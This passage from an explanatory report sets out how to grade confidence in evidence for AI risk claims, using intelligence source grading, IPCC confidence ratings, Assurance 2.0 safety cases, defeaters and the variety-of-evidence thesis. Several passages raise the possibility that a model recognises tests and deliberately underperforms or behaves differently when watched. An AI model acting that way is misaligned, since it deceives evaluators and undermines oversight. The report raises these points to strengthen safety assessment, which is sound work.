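|---|---|
| 1 | 0.366 (poor) |
| 2 | 0.498 (fair) |
| 3 | 0.608 (good) |
| 15 | 0.897 (excellent) |

The study recommends at least three raters. Dropping the criterion on visual information raised agreement among three raters from 0.608 to 0.759, almost as much as doubling the number of raters. The raters graded the quality of whole reports, not levels of confidence, so the study is only indirect evidence about the confidence scale, but it suggests that a register shouldn't rely on one person's grades.

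Averaging removes only the errors that differ between raters. If all fifteen misread a criterion in the same way, they will agree and still be wrong. Some raters complained that the rubric rewarded "box-ticking", because a report could earn marks for including an element even if it was poor. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman argue in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* that basic training improves raters' agreement with each other and with more experienced judges. They left open whether reports that score well are also more accurate. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025) treats standards, accuracy and usefulness to decision makers as three separate, imperfect tests of an analysis.

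### Agreement as a reason for confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, is more explicit about where confidence comes from. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both ratings, but no formula determines the level. Likelihood has its own scale, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. The same word means 55–80% under Directive 203, so a risk register has to specify which scale it uses.

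The two ratings show readers why the authors chose a confidence level. Medium confidence may be based on a few consistent studies, in which case more studies are needed, or on many conflicting ones, in which case the conflict needs to be explained.

But agreement between results is informative only if they could have disagreed. In the invented entry, if the common setup meant that B could only repeat A's result, B's agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 1. An assessor who ignored this would still record high agreement and raise the confidence level. The IPCC guidance describes evidence as most robust when it comes from several independent lines, but it has no separate rating for independence, so readers can't tell from the ratings whether the authors checked it.

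Sources can also agree because they have the same interest. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its intelligence service relied on Maronite Christian informants, who promised that the invaders would be welcomed as liberators. *From Unreliable Sources* points out that the losing side in a civil war benefits from drawing in foreign powers. Such informants would probably make the same promise even if they had never spoken to each other and had no information. When several AI developers each report that their own model is safe, a shared interest could also explain their agreement.

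Agreement on a specific detail is stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer. Suppose two people who have had no contact guess the same seven-digit code. Chance would produce this match once in ten million attempts, so the number almost certainly has a common origin, even if neither person is reliable. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question at random agree half the time. A finding of "no material help" is much closer to a yes-or-no answer than to a seven-digit code. If two evaluators with separate setups found that a model failed at the same unusual step of an attack, their agreement would be stronger evidence.

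### Items A, B and G by source and content

The table applies the Admiralty Code to three items from the invented entry. The example also assumes that the developer's past tests were usually right but missed important abilities in one model, that the outside evaluator has a better record, and that nobody has checked the panel's past estimates.

| Item (invented) | Source | Content, if any other organisation counts as confirmation | Content, after tracing origins |
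|---|---|---|---|
| A: developer's own test | C | 1 | 3 |
| B: outside evaluator's test, with the developer's prompts and tools | B | 1 | 3 |
| G: expert panel's judgement after reading A to F | F | 1, if it agrees with A to C | 6 |

A and B can't raise each other's grade to a 1 because they share a setup. They could get a 2 if other information established the finding, but the high benchmark scores in D and E are evidence against it, so "possibly true" is a fair grade. G gets a 6 because the panel based its estimate on A to F, so there is no separate evidence to compare it with. The code F6 doesn't mean that the panel is wrong, and its members' reasons are worth assessing separately.

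Rating the source reveals facts that medical reviewers would include under risk of bias or overlook. The source factors in ODNI's directive include access, motivation, expertise, and possible bias or deception. The developer in A has the best access to the model and the strongest interest in a reassuring result. The evaluator in B has less at stake but depends on the developer for access, so it may be limited in which version of the model it can test and for how long. An evaluator that wants access to the next model also has a reason to avoid offending the developer. A developer could deceive by reporting only favourable runs, and the model itself could deceive by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested.

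A letter can't express the direction of a source's interest, which affects good news and bad news differently. In the earlier calculation, a test reported no material help 30% of the time if the model could help and 90% of the time if it couldn't. Suppose the developer's interest raises these invented figures to 60% and 95%. Then the likelihood ratios for its two possible reports are

no help reported: 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63

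help reported: 0.40 / 0.05 = 8

The developer's reassuring report lowers the probability that the model can help from 50% to 39%, whereas the same result from the original test lowers it to 25%. A report that the model can help raises the probability to 89%, slightly above the 88% for the original test. A source's report is therefore stronger evidence when it goes against the source's interest. A developer's interest isn't always obvious, since a reputation for powerful models may attract some customers.

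Letter grades also need a record of successes and failures, and few AI evaluators have a long one. A finding that a model gives no material help goes unchallenged unless somebody later gets the model to show the ability, so a clean record may only mean that nobody looked. *From Unreliable Sources* warns that an adversary can also build up a source's record with true but trivial reports before slipping in one important lie. A similar problem can arise with an honest developer, because a good record on abilities that are easy to test is weak evidence that its harder tests are reliable.

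Neither grade covers the quality of the method. An honest evaluator with an excellent record can still run a test with too few attempts or poor tools, or accurately report the performance of a model that was holding back.

The code also has no place to record that B used A's prompts and tools. In the table, the assessor who noticed this lowered both content grades from 1 to 3. A reader who sees only C3 and B3 can't tell why, and may still count them as two separate, moderately credible findings. Directive 203 has the same gap, because its source factors describe the quality of each source but not whether one depends on another. A risk register needs to state the connection in words next to the grades.

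## Confidence in the argument that links evidence to a risk claim

An assessor can grade every test correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, because the conclusion also depends on the reasoning that connects the tests to the claim. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and nuclear plants set out that reasoning in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Writing the reasoning down lets reviewers challenge each step, including assumptions that a grade such as B3 leaves out.

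### The measured claim and the useful claim

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and assessing these arguments. Each argument has the main claim at the top, supporting subclaims below it, and evidence at the bottom. A step may have a side-claim, which states the conditions under which the step is sound.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from software testing. Testers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines that a fault could switch back on. They run tests and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. This evidence directly supports only the claim that the tests achieved a specified coverage. To conclude that there is no unreachable code, the testers also need a side-claim that they measured coverage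 on the program that actually runs. If they measured it on the source code instead, the measurement is still accurate, but the conclusion no longer follows.

The gap between a claim about "something measured" and a claim about "something useful" is easy to miss. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), who use these terms in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recall a case from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Planes that returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These counts seemed to favour armouring the fuselage, but they left out the planes that did not return. They therefore showed where a plane could take hits and survive, and the statistician Abraham Wald recommended armouring the areas where returning planes had fewer holes.

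*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an illustrative case about cyber misuse. One step in the case goes from a measured claim, that no new type of cyberattack has so far caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection, to a useful claim, that no new AI-enabled attack will do so. This step holds only if AI-enabled attacks would be no more damaging than past ones, which is close to what the case is supposed to establish.

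In the invented entry, test A supports the measured claim that the model gave no material help with the developer's prompts and tools. The useful claim is that the model could not materially help untrained users. To infer the useful claim from the measured one, the assessors need two side-claims, first that the prompts and tools brought out what the model can do, and second that the test tasks resemble the attacks such users would attempt. Tests B and C used the same prompts and tools, so they also depend on the first side-claim. Under Assurance 2.0, assessors multiply their confidence in the tests by their confidence in the side-claim. If they are 70% confident in the first side-claim, the argument can't give them more than 70% confidence in the useful claim, however many tests share those prompts and tools.

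### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, according to which of these they cast doubt on. The examples in the table are invented objections to test A.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Another team gets the model to guide a novice through a complete attack |
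| Undermining | The evidence | The test server crashed during half the runs, and the testers recorded those runs as failures by the model |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The testers allowed one attempt at each task, but real users can keep trying |

Each kind of defeater calls for a different response. If a rebutting result holds up, the assessors have to give up the claim. If they find an undermining defeater, the claim may still be true, and the testers can repair the server and run the test again. For an undercutting defeater, the testers need a different test with more attempts. Repeating the original test would not help, because its result was already accurate.

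An undercutting defeater is often a rebuttal of a side-claim. In the cyber case, one claim is that the developer will take the model offline within a day if the safety case fails. The evidence is a successful drill of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the drill was representative of real conditions. Barrett and colleagues add the defeater that staff might not follow the protocol under pressure, when a shutdown would cost the company money. The drill still succeeded, but its success is then poor evidence about a real emergency.

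Until the assessors resolve a defeater, they must treat the claim it casts doubt on, and every claim that depends on that claim, as unsupported. They may refute the defeater, or accept it and change the system or the argument. They may also record it as a residual doubt if the remaining risk is small enough. But small doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a program that checks code, where 10 minor warnings might be acceptable but 100 would not.

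Developers are poorly placed to find defeaters in their own cases, because they want the argument to succeed. They might test a model on tasks that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous ability. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers appoint challengers, first from inside the company and then from outside it, explicitly to find flaws. They cite an external review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. One participant attributed the discovery partly to the fact that the reviewers were not strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

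They leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore the earlier confidence or raise it further. By the likelihood ratio, the answer depends on how hard the challengers looked. A thorough search that finds no serious flaw is evidence for the claim, but one afternoon's search that finds none should hardly change confidence.

### Weak evidence behind a high probability

Once an argument has survived these challenges, assessors may want to put a number on their confidence. The obvious choice is the probability of the claim given the evidence, written P(C | E). This number can be high merely because the claim was probable to begin with. To see what the evidence contributed, Bloomfield and Rushby use confirmation measures, including one published by John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking:

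Keynes measure = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good measure = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

The Keynes measure compares the probability of the claim after the evidence with its probability before. The Good measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Both are zero when the evidence is irrelevant and positive when it supports the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby show the difference with a model of software testing. A system has a 99% chance of being correct if its specification is correct, and a 50% chance if the specification is wrong. The specification has a 99% chance of being correct, so the system has a 98.5% chance of being correct before anyone tests it. The procedure that decides whether each test has passed may also be faulty, and nobody checks it. In a second version of the model, the assessors first require a high rating for how easily testers can check the system against its specification,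 which makes that procedure more reliable.

| | Basic testing | Testing after the extra check |
|---|---|---|
| A correct system passes | 98.53% | 99.45% |
| An incorrect system passes | 33.07% | 13.33% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Probability that a system which passed is correct | 99.49% | 99.85% |
| Probability that a system which failed is correct | 59.21% | 36.33% |

The testing was weaker than the 99.49% alone would suggest. An incorrect system has a one-in-three chance of passing, and a system that fails is still more likely to be correct than not. Passing the tests raised the probability by only one percentage point. In base-10 logarithms, the Keynes measure is 0.004 and the Good measure is 0.47. The likelihood ratio is about 3, so a pass is only as strong as the result of the invented test A. The extra check more than doubles the ratio, but the final probability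 barely moves because it was already close to 100%.

The Keynes measure is useful for asking what a piece of evidence changed. But when a claim starts at 98.5%, even a perfect test can't score more than about 0.007, because the probability has so little room to rise. The Good measure doesn't depend on the starting probability, so it is better for comparing tests across a risk register. To use it, assessors also have to ask how often the test would give the same result if the claim were false.

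Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the inputs for illustration. Recalculating from their printed input tables gives a pass rate of about 14% for incorrect systems under basic testing, rather than 33%. The likelihood ratio would then be about 7, which is better but would still move a reader from even odds to only 87%.

Assessors also need to apply the measures to the right claim. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, somebody draws a card and reports that it is an ace, which raises the probability of the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the report is no evidence that the card is red, because half the aces are black. So strong evidence for one claim isn't always evidence for another claim that follows from it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measuring how strongly the evidence supports the useful claim, which for benchmarks D and E is the claim about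 untrained users.

Assessors decide how high a measure must be for the evidence to be good enough. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 has no general threshold, presumably because the right one depends on how dangerous the system is.

### Chains of claims that must all hold

Many risk claims need several subclaims to be true together. In the cyber safety case, the developer undertakes to detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires three things to happen in sequence. Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities for the evidence behind each link and reduced them for doubts about the side-claims. The results are illustrations, not measurements:

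| Link in the chain | Confidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 48% | 52% |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection | 81% | 19% |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim failing | 56% | 44% |

The product rule multiplies the confidences:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 ≈ 0.218

The sum-of-doubts rule adds the doubts and subtracts the total from 1:

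1 − (0.52 + 0.19 + 0.44) = −0.15

A probability can't be negative, so the result becomes 0. The same estimates therefore give 21.8% by one rule and 0 by the other.

The rules differ in what they assume about how the links are related. Adding the doubts gives the worst case, because the chance that at least one link fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds whether or not the links are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe the rule as assuming independence. A result of 0 means that these estimates provide no guarantee about the claim, which may still be true. At the other extreme, if the links tend to succeed or fail together, the chain could be as probable as its weakest link, 48%, but no more.

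The product rule gives a value in between. It is correct if the links are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that they are, because the same budget and staff may support all three. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is exact here, because each estimate already assumes that the earlier links have succeeded. The wording of the claims partly supports this, since the five days for the update start only at detection. But the product is exact only if the people making the estimates actually made that assumption. An assessor who learned that a developer detects every new attack within a day might well conclude that the developer is also competent at updates, and raise the second estimate.

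Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95% for the whole chain. It has seven components: the evidence for each link, a side-claim for each link, and a side-claim that no time is lost between them. If all seven have the same confidence, *p*, then

product rule: *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.27%

sum of doubts: 1 − 7(1 − *p*) = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 99.29%

Both rules require about 99.3% confidence in each component. They give nearly the same figure because small doubts hardly overlap. That much confidence would be very hard to justify for a claim about what executives will do in an emergency, and this chain is only a fragment of a full safety case. For a potential catastrophe, even 95% might not be enough.

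Both rules also penalise thoroughness. If the assessors notice an eighth condition and are 99% confident in it, the product falls from 95% to about 94%, even though the argument always depended on that condition and is now more complete. A vague argument with few stated assumptions can therefore score better than a careful one. This is one reason to use the numbers to compare parts of an argument instead of treating the total as a measure of safety. In the chain above, raising confidence in detection to 90% would lift the product from 22% to 41%, whereas raising confidence in the update to 90% would lift it only to 24%, so the developer should work on detection first.

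Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, though they keep the product for chains like this one. Their newer method uses different calculations for different kinds of argument, including several separate lines of argument for one claim. If the subclaims cover different parts of a risk, for instance, assessors average their confidence in each subclaim, weighted by its share of the risk. Suppose one hazard accounts for 60% of the risk, another for 30%, and everything else for 10%, and confidence in handling them is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. If the assessors are 99% confident that this division is complete, the overall confidence is 89.6%.

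### The dispute over numerical confidence

In 2016, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance cases. Proponents had usually illustrated their methods with examples and seldom tested them in experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that the methods could produce implausible results. Barrett and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway wanted further validation before anyone used such methods to help justify putting a critical system into service.

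Six of the 12 methods used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, which lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. After the invented test A, for example, an assessor might assign 0.6 to "the model cannot help", 0.1 to "it can", and 0.3 to "either". The belief in "cannot help" is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief in the opposite, is 0.9. This is a natural way to separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. However, Dempster's original rule for combining sources assumes that they are independent. Combining A with an identical result from B would raise the belief from 0.6 to about 0.82, but if B could only repeat A's result, the belief should stay at 0.6. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby take the number of alternatives as a sign that nobody has settled the details.

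Many of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples apply to several methods. In one, an argument has 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Most methods still give high confidence in the main claim, even if the weak subclaim is essential. In another, two subclaims have confidences of 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence.

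A third counterexample concerns a method by Zhao and colleagues that uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another. The argument is that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. This works only if the list is complete, but changing the confidence in its completeness hardly affects the result:

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, Zhao and colleagues | Confidence in safety, Bloomfield and Rushby |
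|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.460% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.404% | 0.009% |

The last column comes from Bloomfield and Rushby's reply of December 2025. They treat the completeness of the list of subclaims as a side-claim and multiply by their confidence in it, so the result is very low if the list is almost certainly incomplete. Their main defence is that assessors should calculate confidence only after they have checked the argument's logic and resolved its defeaters. Nobody could accept a side-claim with 0.01% confidence as true, so the argument in the bottom row would fail before anyone did the arithmetic. The same check would catch the one very weak subclaim among 20. They criticise Dempster-Shafer methods for trying to judge the logic of an argument, the objections to it and its strength all at once.

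This answer works better for extreme cases than for moderate ones. Suppose assessors have 99% confidence in 19 subclaims and have accepted a twentieth as true with only 70%. The simple average is 97.6%, which still hides the weak subclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby expect assessors to notice the 70% and investigate, but the safeguard is then the individual figure rather than the total.

They reply that the example of splitting a subclaim is contrived, because ten smaller tests would each give less confidence than one large test. Their weighted average offers a simpler solution, since the result stays at 72.5% if the ten parts share the original subclaim's weight. This only works if the assessors have good reasons for the weights they choose, and for AI risks they will often have to guess.

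The reply doesn't provide the validation demanded. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with calculations and invented examples, but offer no evidence that systems with higher scores turn out to be safer. Doubts about quantitative methods also appeared in a study cited by Barrett and colleagues, in which researchers asked 19 practitioners how they gain confidence in assurance cases. Thirteen had negative views of these methods, one had a positive view, and five had no clear opinion.

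Words have drawbacks of their own. Before the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite this as a reason for using numbers. They also describe a calculation that shows why confidence in an argument matters for a risk entry. If *p* is the probability that the argument is correct, then

overall risk = *p* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it is wrong)

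Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly likelihood of a harm is 0.1% if an argument is correct and 10% if it is wrong, and that the assessors are 95% confident in the argument. The overall likelihood is then about 0.6%, six times the 0.1% that follows from the argument alone. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Even if the assessors don't trust the 95% or the 10%, leaving them out would mean assuming that the argument is certainly correct.

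### Safety cases that rely on tests of a finished model

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the safety case without much of the practice that supports it in other fields. Aircraft engineers reduce hazards throughout the design of an engine, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of their case. In existing safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it.

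This weakens the usual argument for adopting safety cases, that they have worked in other industries. That record is relevant to AI only if AI developers also adopt the methods behind it. Feakins and colleagues warn that otherwise the result may be "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They acknowledge that some AI researchers discuss earlier stages of development, but find the discussion too brief.

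They also criticise the template by AISI researchers that Barrett and colleagues based their cyber case on. In the template, evidence appears directly beneath the claim that the model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence is sufficient. The seven-day chain supplies some of that missing argument. It also shows how ambitious the claim is, since a model that goes offline after a week could do damage during that week.

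Feakins and colleagues want developers to collect evidence during development, during deployment and after release. To address the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, a developer might examine the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards, and record who accepted the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI, and they don't propose a way to measure confidence in the resulting case.

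Evidence from development is limited because AI developers can't reliably predict which abilities a model will lose when they remove some of its training data. They would still need tests to find out, whereas engineers can often calculate how a design change will affect an engine. This evidence could still be valuable in the invented entry, where A, B and C are all tests of the finished model with the same prompts and tools. A record that the developer had removed working attack code from the training data would be modest evidence that the model can't help novices, and it would remain evidence even if those prompts and tools turned out to be poor.

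## What makes two pieces of evidence independent

Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent given a claim if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help us predict the other. Assessors can multiply the likelihood ratios only if this independence holds both when the claim is true and when it is false.

### Independence if the claim is true and if it is false

In the invented entry, let C be the claim that the model could materially help untrained users. Let E1 be a result of "no help" from test A, and E2 the same result from test B. The two results are conditionally independent if

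P(E1 & E2 | C) = P(E1 | C) × P(E2 | C)

P(E1 & E2 | not C) = P(E1 | not C) × P(E2 | not C)

If the model can help, B is equally likely to miss the ability whether or not A missed it. If the model can't help, B is equally likely to report this correctly whether or not A did.

The table uses the earlier figures, in which each test reports no help 30% of the time if the model can help and 90% of the time if it can't. The assessor starts at even odds, so A alone would lower the probability of the claim to 25%.

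| Are the tests independent? | Both report no help if the model can help | Both report no help if it can't | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, in both situations | 9% | 81% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Only if the model can't help | 30% | 81% | 0.37 | 27% |
| Only if the model can help | 9% | 90% | 0.10 | 9% |
| No, B always repeats A | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 25% |

If poor prompts cause every miss, B will miss the ability whenever A does. The tests may still make separate mistakes about a model that can't help, for example through scoring errors. In that case, B's reassuring result slightly raises the probability of the claim from what it was after A, to 27%. This is because B was certain to report no help if the model can help and A missed it, but had only a 90% chance of reporting no help if the model can't, given its 10% chance of a false alarm.

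Dependence between two tests matters most in the situation where their results would be wrong. If both tests report that a model provides no help, they are wrong only if it can help, so assessors should first ask whether the tests would tend to miss a real ability together. If both report that the model helps, assessors should ask whether the tests would tend to raise a false alarm together.

### Why good tests agree

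Two accurate tests usually agree because they respond to the same fact. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) cites an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson, in which a newspaper and a radio station normally report the same score for a baseball game, but each can still be a separate check on the result.

The invented tests show the same effect. If the claim is as likely to be true as false, B reports no help 60% of the time. After A has reported no help, that figure rises to 75%, even if the tests are conditionally independent. It rises only because A's result makes it more likely that the model can't help.

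A better sign of dependence is that two tests tend to be wrong about the same models. Suppose researchers later learn which models could help novices, and find that each test missed 30% of them. If the tests' errors were independent, about 9% of those models would have got past both tests, compared with 30% if the errors were entirely shared. Few AI evaluators have records of which models their tests got wrong, so assessors mostly have to judge dependence from how people designed and ran the tests.

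### What a second result adds

A short formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem, gives the effect of a second result once the first is known:

P(C | E1, E2) / P(C | E1) = P(E2 | C, E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second result changes the probability of the claim. The right side is the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by the result's overall probability, with both probabilities calculated given the first result. If the tests are independent, the factor is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4, and the probability of the claim falls from 25% to 10%. If B can only repeat A, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the probability of the claim stays at 25%.

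An assessor can apply this without any numbers by asking, before opening the second report, whether it could realistically contradict the first.

### Four substitutes for independence

Independence of errors is hard to observe, so people often check an easier substitute. Stegenga and Menon call the usual one "ontic independence", meaning that the lines of evidence depend on different materials, assumptions or theories. For AI evidence, people commonly check whether the organisations, methods or data differ, and whether the people involved had no contact with each other.

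Different organisations can make the same mistake if they share methods. The government institute behind test C has no stake in the developer's success, but it used the developer's prompts. If one developer ran two tests with separate prompts, tools and scoring, most of the errors would be separate, although the developer's stake in the results could still distort both.

Agreement between different methods can be weaker evidence than it appears if they all depend on the same doubtful step. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues used six kinds of analysis, including enzymes and ultraviolet absorption, to argue that the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another is DNA. All six used material that the team had purified in the same way. Chemical tests of the time could miss up to 5% protein, and critics suspected that traces of protein caused the transformation. Avery's team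 turned out to be right. Other biologists reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome, which they saw with both light and electron microscopes, but most scientists now think that the preparation of the samples created it.

Two sets of data can share an alternative explanation. Climate change makes high temperatures more probable in both the Canadian Prairies and Eastern Europe, but El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can also raise temperatures in both places. Claveau and Grenier use this example in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* to show that two sets of data can be partly independent.

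People who have never been in contact can still make the same mistake. For example, two witnesses who stood behind the same pillar had the same blocked view. The earlier test for informants requires that no information passed between them, which rules out copying but not a common interest, a common blind spot or a textbook error that both learned.

Two tests can safely rely on the same thing if it is almost certainly sound. Stegenga and Menon point out that two microscopes may both rely on wave optics, but the theory is so well established that sharing it is no reason to discount the microscopes' agreement. Assessors therefore need to list only the shared elements that have a real chance of being wrong.

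Even completely separate methods don't guarantee independent evidence. In an invented murder case from Stegenga and Menon, half of the suspects live in La Jolla, and the killer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood. Among the others, both figures are 40%. Either clue alone raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. The laboratory tests on hair and blood have nothing in common, so the dependence comes from how the two features occur together among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common.

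### Four hard cases

The table applies the definition to cases in which two results are separate in some respects but not in others.

| Case | Errors the second result could reveal | Errors both results would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Testers run one test twice with new random seeds, which vary the model's answers | An unusually lucky or unlucky run | Poor prompts, faulty scoring, unrealistic tasks |
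| Two teams read the same logs | One team's misreading | Missing logs, a badly run test |
| Two unlike tests examine a model that may recognise tests | A design flaw in one of them | The model holding back in both |
| A rival replicates a result with the original code | Invented or selectively reported results | A bug in the code |

Whether the repeated runs are independent depends on the claim. For a claim about how often the model succeeds with this setup, they are independent, because once the true success rate is fixed, one run's result doesn't help predict the next. For a claim about whether the model could help novices, they are far from independent, because they have nearly everything in common. If the 30% chance of a miss consists of 20 percentage points from poor prompts and 10 from bad luck, more runs can reduce only the 10 points from luck. Similarly, two readings of the logs are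 good checks on what the logs contain but poor checks on what the model can do.

The two unlike tests could pass all four substitute checks, with different organisations, methods and data and no contact between the testers. But a model that could help novices might recognise both as tests and deliberately underperform. A model without that ability has none to conceal, so this dependence exists only if the claim that the model can help novices is true, which is when it most weakens a finding of "no help".

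The value of the rival's replication depends on what readers doubted about the original result. A rival has no reason to protect the first team, so its agreement is strong evidence against cherry-picking, but almost no evidence against a bug.

### The thesis that varied evidence confirms more

Because a chain of claims demands very high confidence in every link, Barrett and colleagues suggest that results might improve if several diverse sub-arguments supported a single claim. This relies on what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, that more varied evidence confirms a claim more strongly, other things being equal. The last condition means that the claim starts at the same probability and that each item would be equally strong alone. For results from different sources, the argument is roughly this:

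1. Any source may be faulty, and a faulty source can support a false claim.
2. If two supporting results come from one source, a single fault can explain both.
3. If they come from separate sources, it takes two faults to give a false claim the same support.
4. Two separate faults are less probable than one.
5. Two results from separate sources therefore confirm the claim more strongly than two from one source.

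Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found an exception. In their model, a reliable instrument is always right and an unreliable one gives random answers. A single fault doesn't fully explain two positive reports from the same instrument, because an unreliable instrument would have to give a positive report by chance twice. If this is improbable, the second report is a reason to trust the instrument, and so its first report too.

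In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a 50% probability. Its observable consequence occurs 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 10% of the time if it is false. Each instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one gives a positive report 20% of the time. The trust figures below follow from these inputs.

| | Two positive reports from one instrument | One positive report from each of two instruments |
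|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis | 80% | 77% |
| Probability that a given instrument is reliable | 76% | 46% |

So dependence between results can also strengthen evidence. If *r* is the chance that an instrument is reliable and *a* is the chance that an unreliable one gives a positive report, then a repeat from the same instrument is better when

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *r*) > 1/2

This requires both *r* and *a* to be below 50%. The instrument must be more likely than not to be unreliable at the outset, and an unreliable instrument must give positive reports less than half the time.

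### Claveau's repair and its limits

Faulty instruments often make the same error every time rather than answering at random. A test with poor prompts, for example, tends to miss the same ability on every run. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) therefore modelled an unreliable source as one with a fixed bias, which always gives the same answer. A second report from the same source about the same thing is then certain to match the first, so it adds no evidence. With the inputs from the example above, two reports from one instrument leave the probability of the hypothesis at 65%, the same as one report, while reports from two instruments still raise it to 77%, so the exception disappears.

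Claveau found another problem when he allowed sources to be partly independent. A small increase in independence could weaken the confirmation. This happened in his model only if the sources were at least 82% likely to be unreliable, so he suggested limiting the thesis to reasonably trustworthy sources.

Claveau and Grenier later showed that this limit isn't enough, because pieces of evidence can also concern different consequences of the hypothesis. In their example, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 50% and two possible consequences. Each consequence occurs 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. A single source has a 75% chance of being reliable. If it is unreliable, it always gives the same answer, which has a one-third chance of being positive.

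A positive report on one trace raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%, and asking the source the same question again leaves it there. But if the source also reports the other trace, that probability falls to 67%. Both traces appear only about 11% of the time even when the hypothesis is true, so two positive reports begin to suggest that the source is biased. The probability that the source always says yes rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. The more varied evidence therefore confirms the hypothesis less strongly, even though the source was probably reliable at the start. A similar reversal can occur with two separate sources.

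Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, rejects the part of this criticism that concerns partial independence. Claveau's way of measuring partial independence gives some combinations of events a negative probability, about −0.3% in one case. With a simpler measure, greater independence between sources always strengthens confirmation in Claveau's 2013 model. Bovens and Hartmann's exception still holds after this correction, and so does the example with two traces, because it doesn't involve partial independence.

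### What remains for a risk assessor

Stegenga and Menon prove that two items of evidence together always confirm a claim more than either does alone if they meet two conditions. Each item must support the claim by itself, and the two must be conditionally independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. This is consistent with Bovens and Hartmann's result, because they compare evidence from a second source with a repeat from the first, rather than with a single item.

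The guaranteed increase may be small, and it is hard to know whether the conditions hold, especially if the claim is false. The philosopher Jonah Schupbach points out that a claim can be false in many ways, some of which may explain both results. In the invented entry, the model might score well on both benchmarks, D and E, because it is excellent at solving security problems, even though it guides novices too poorly to help them. Taking E's problems from a different source wouldn't remove this dependence.

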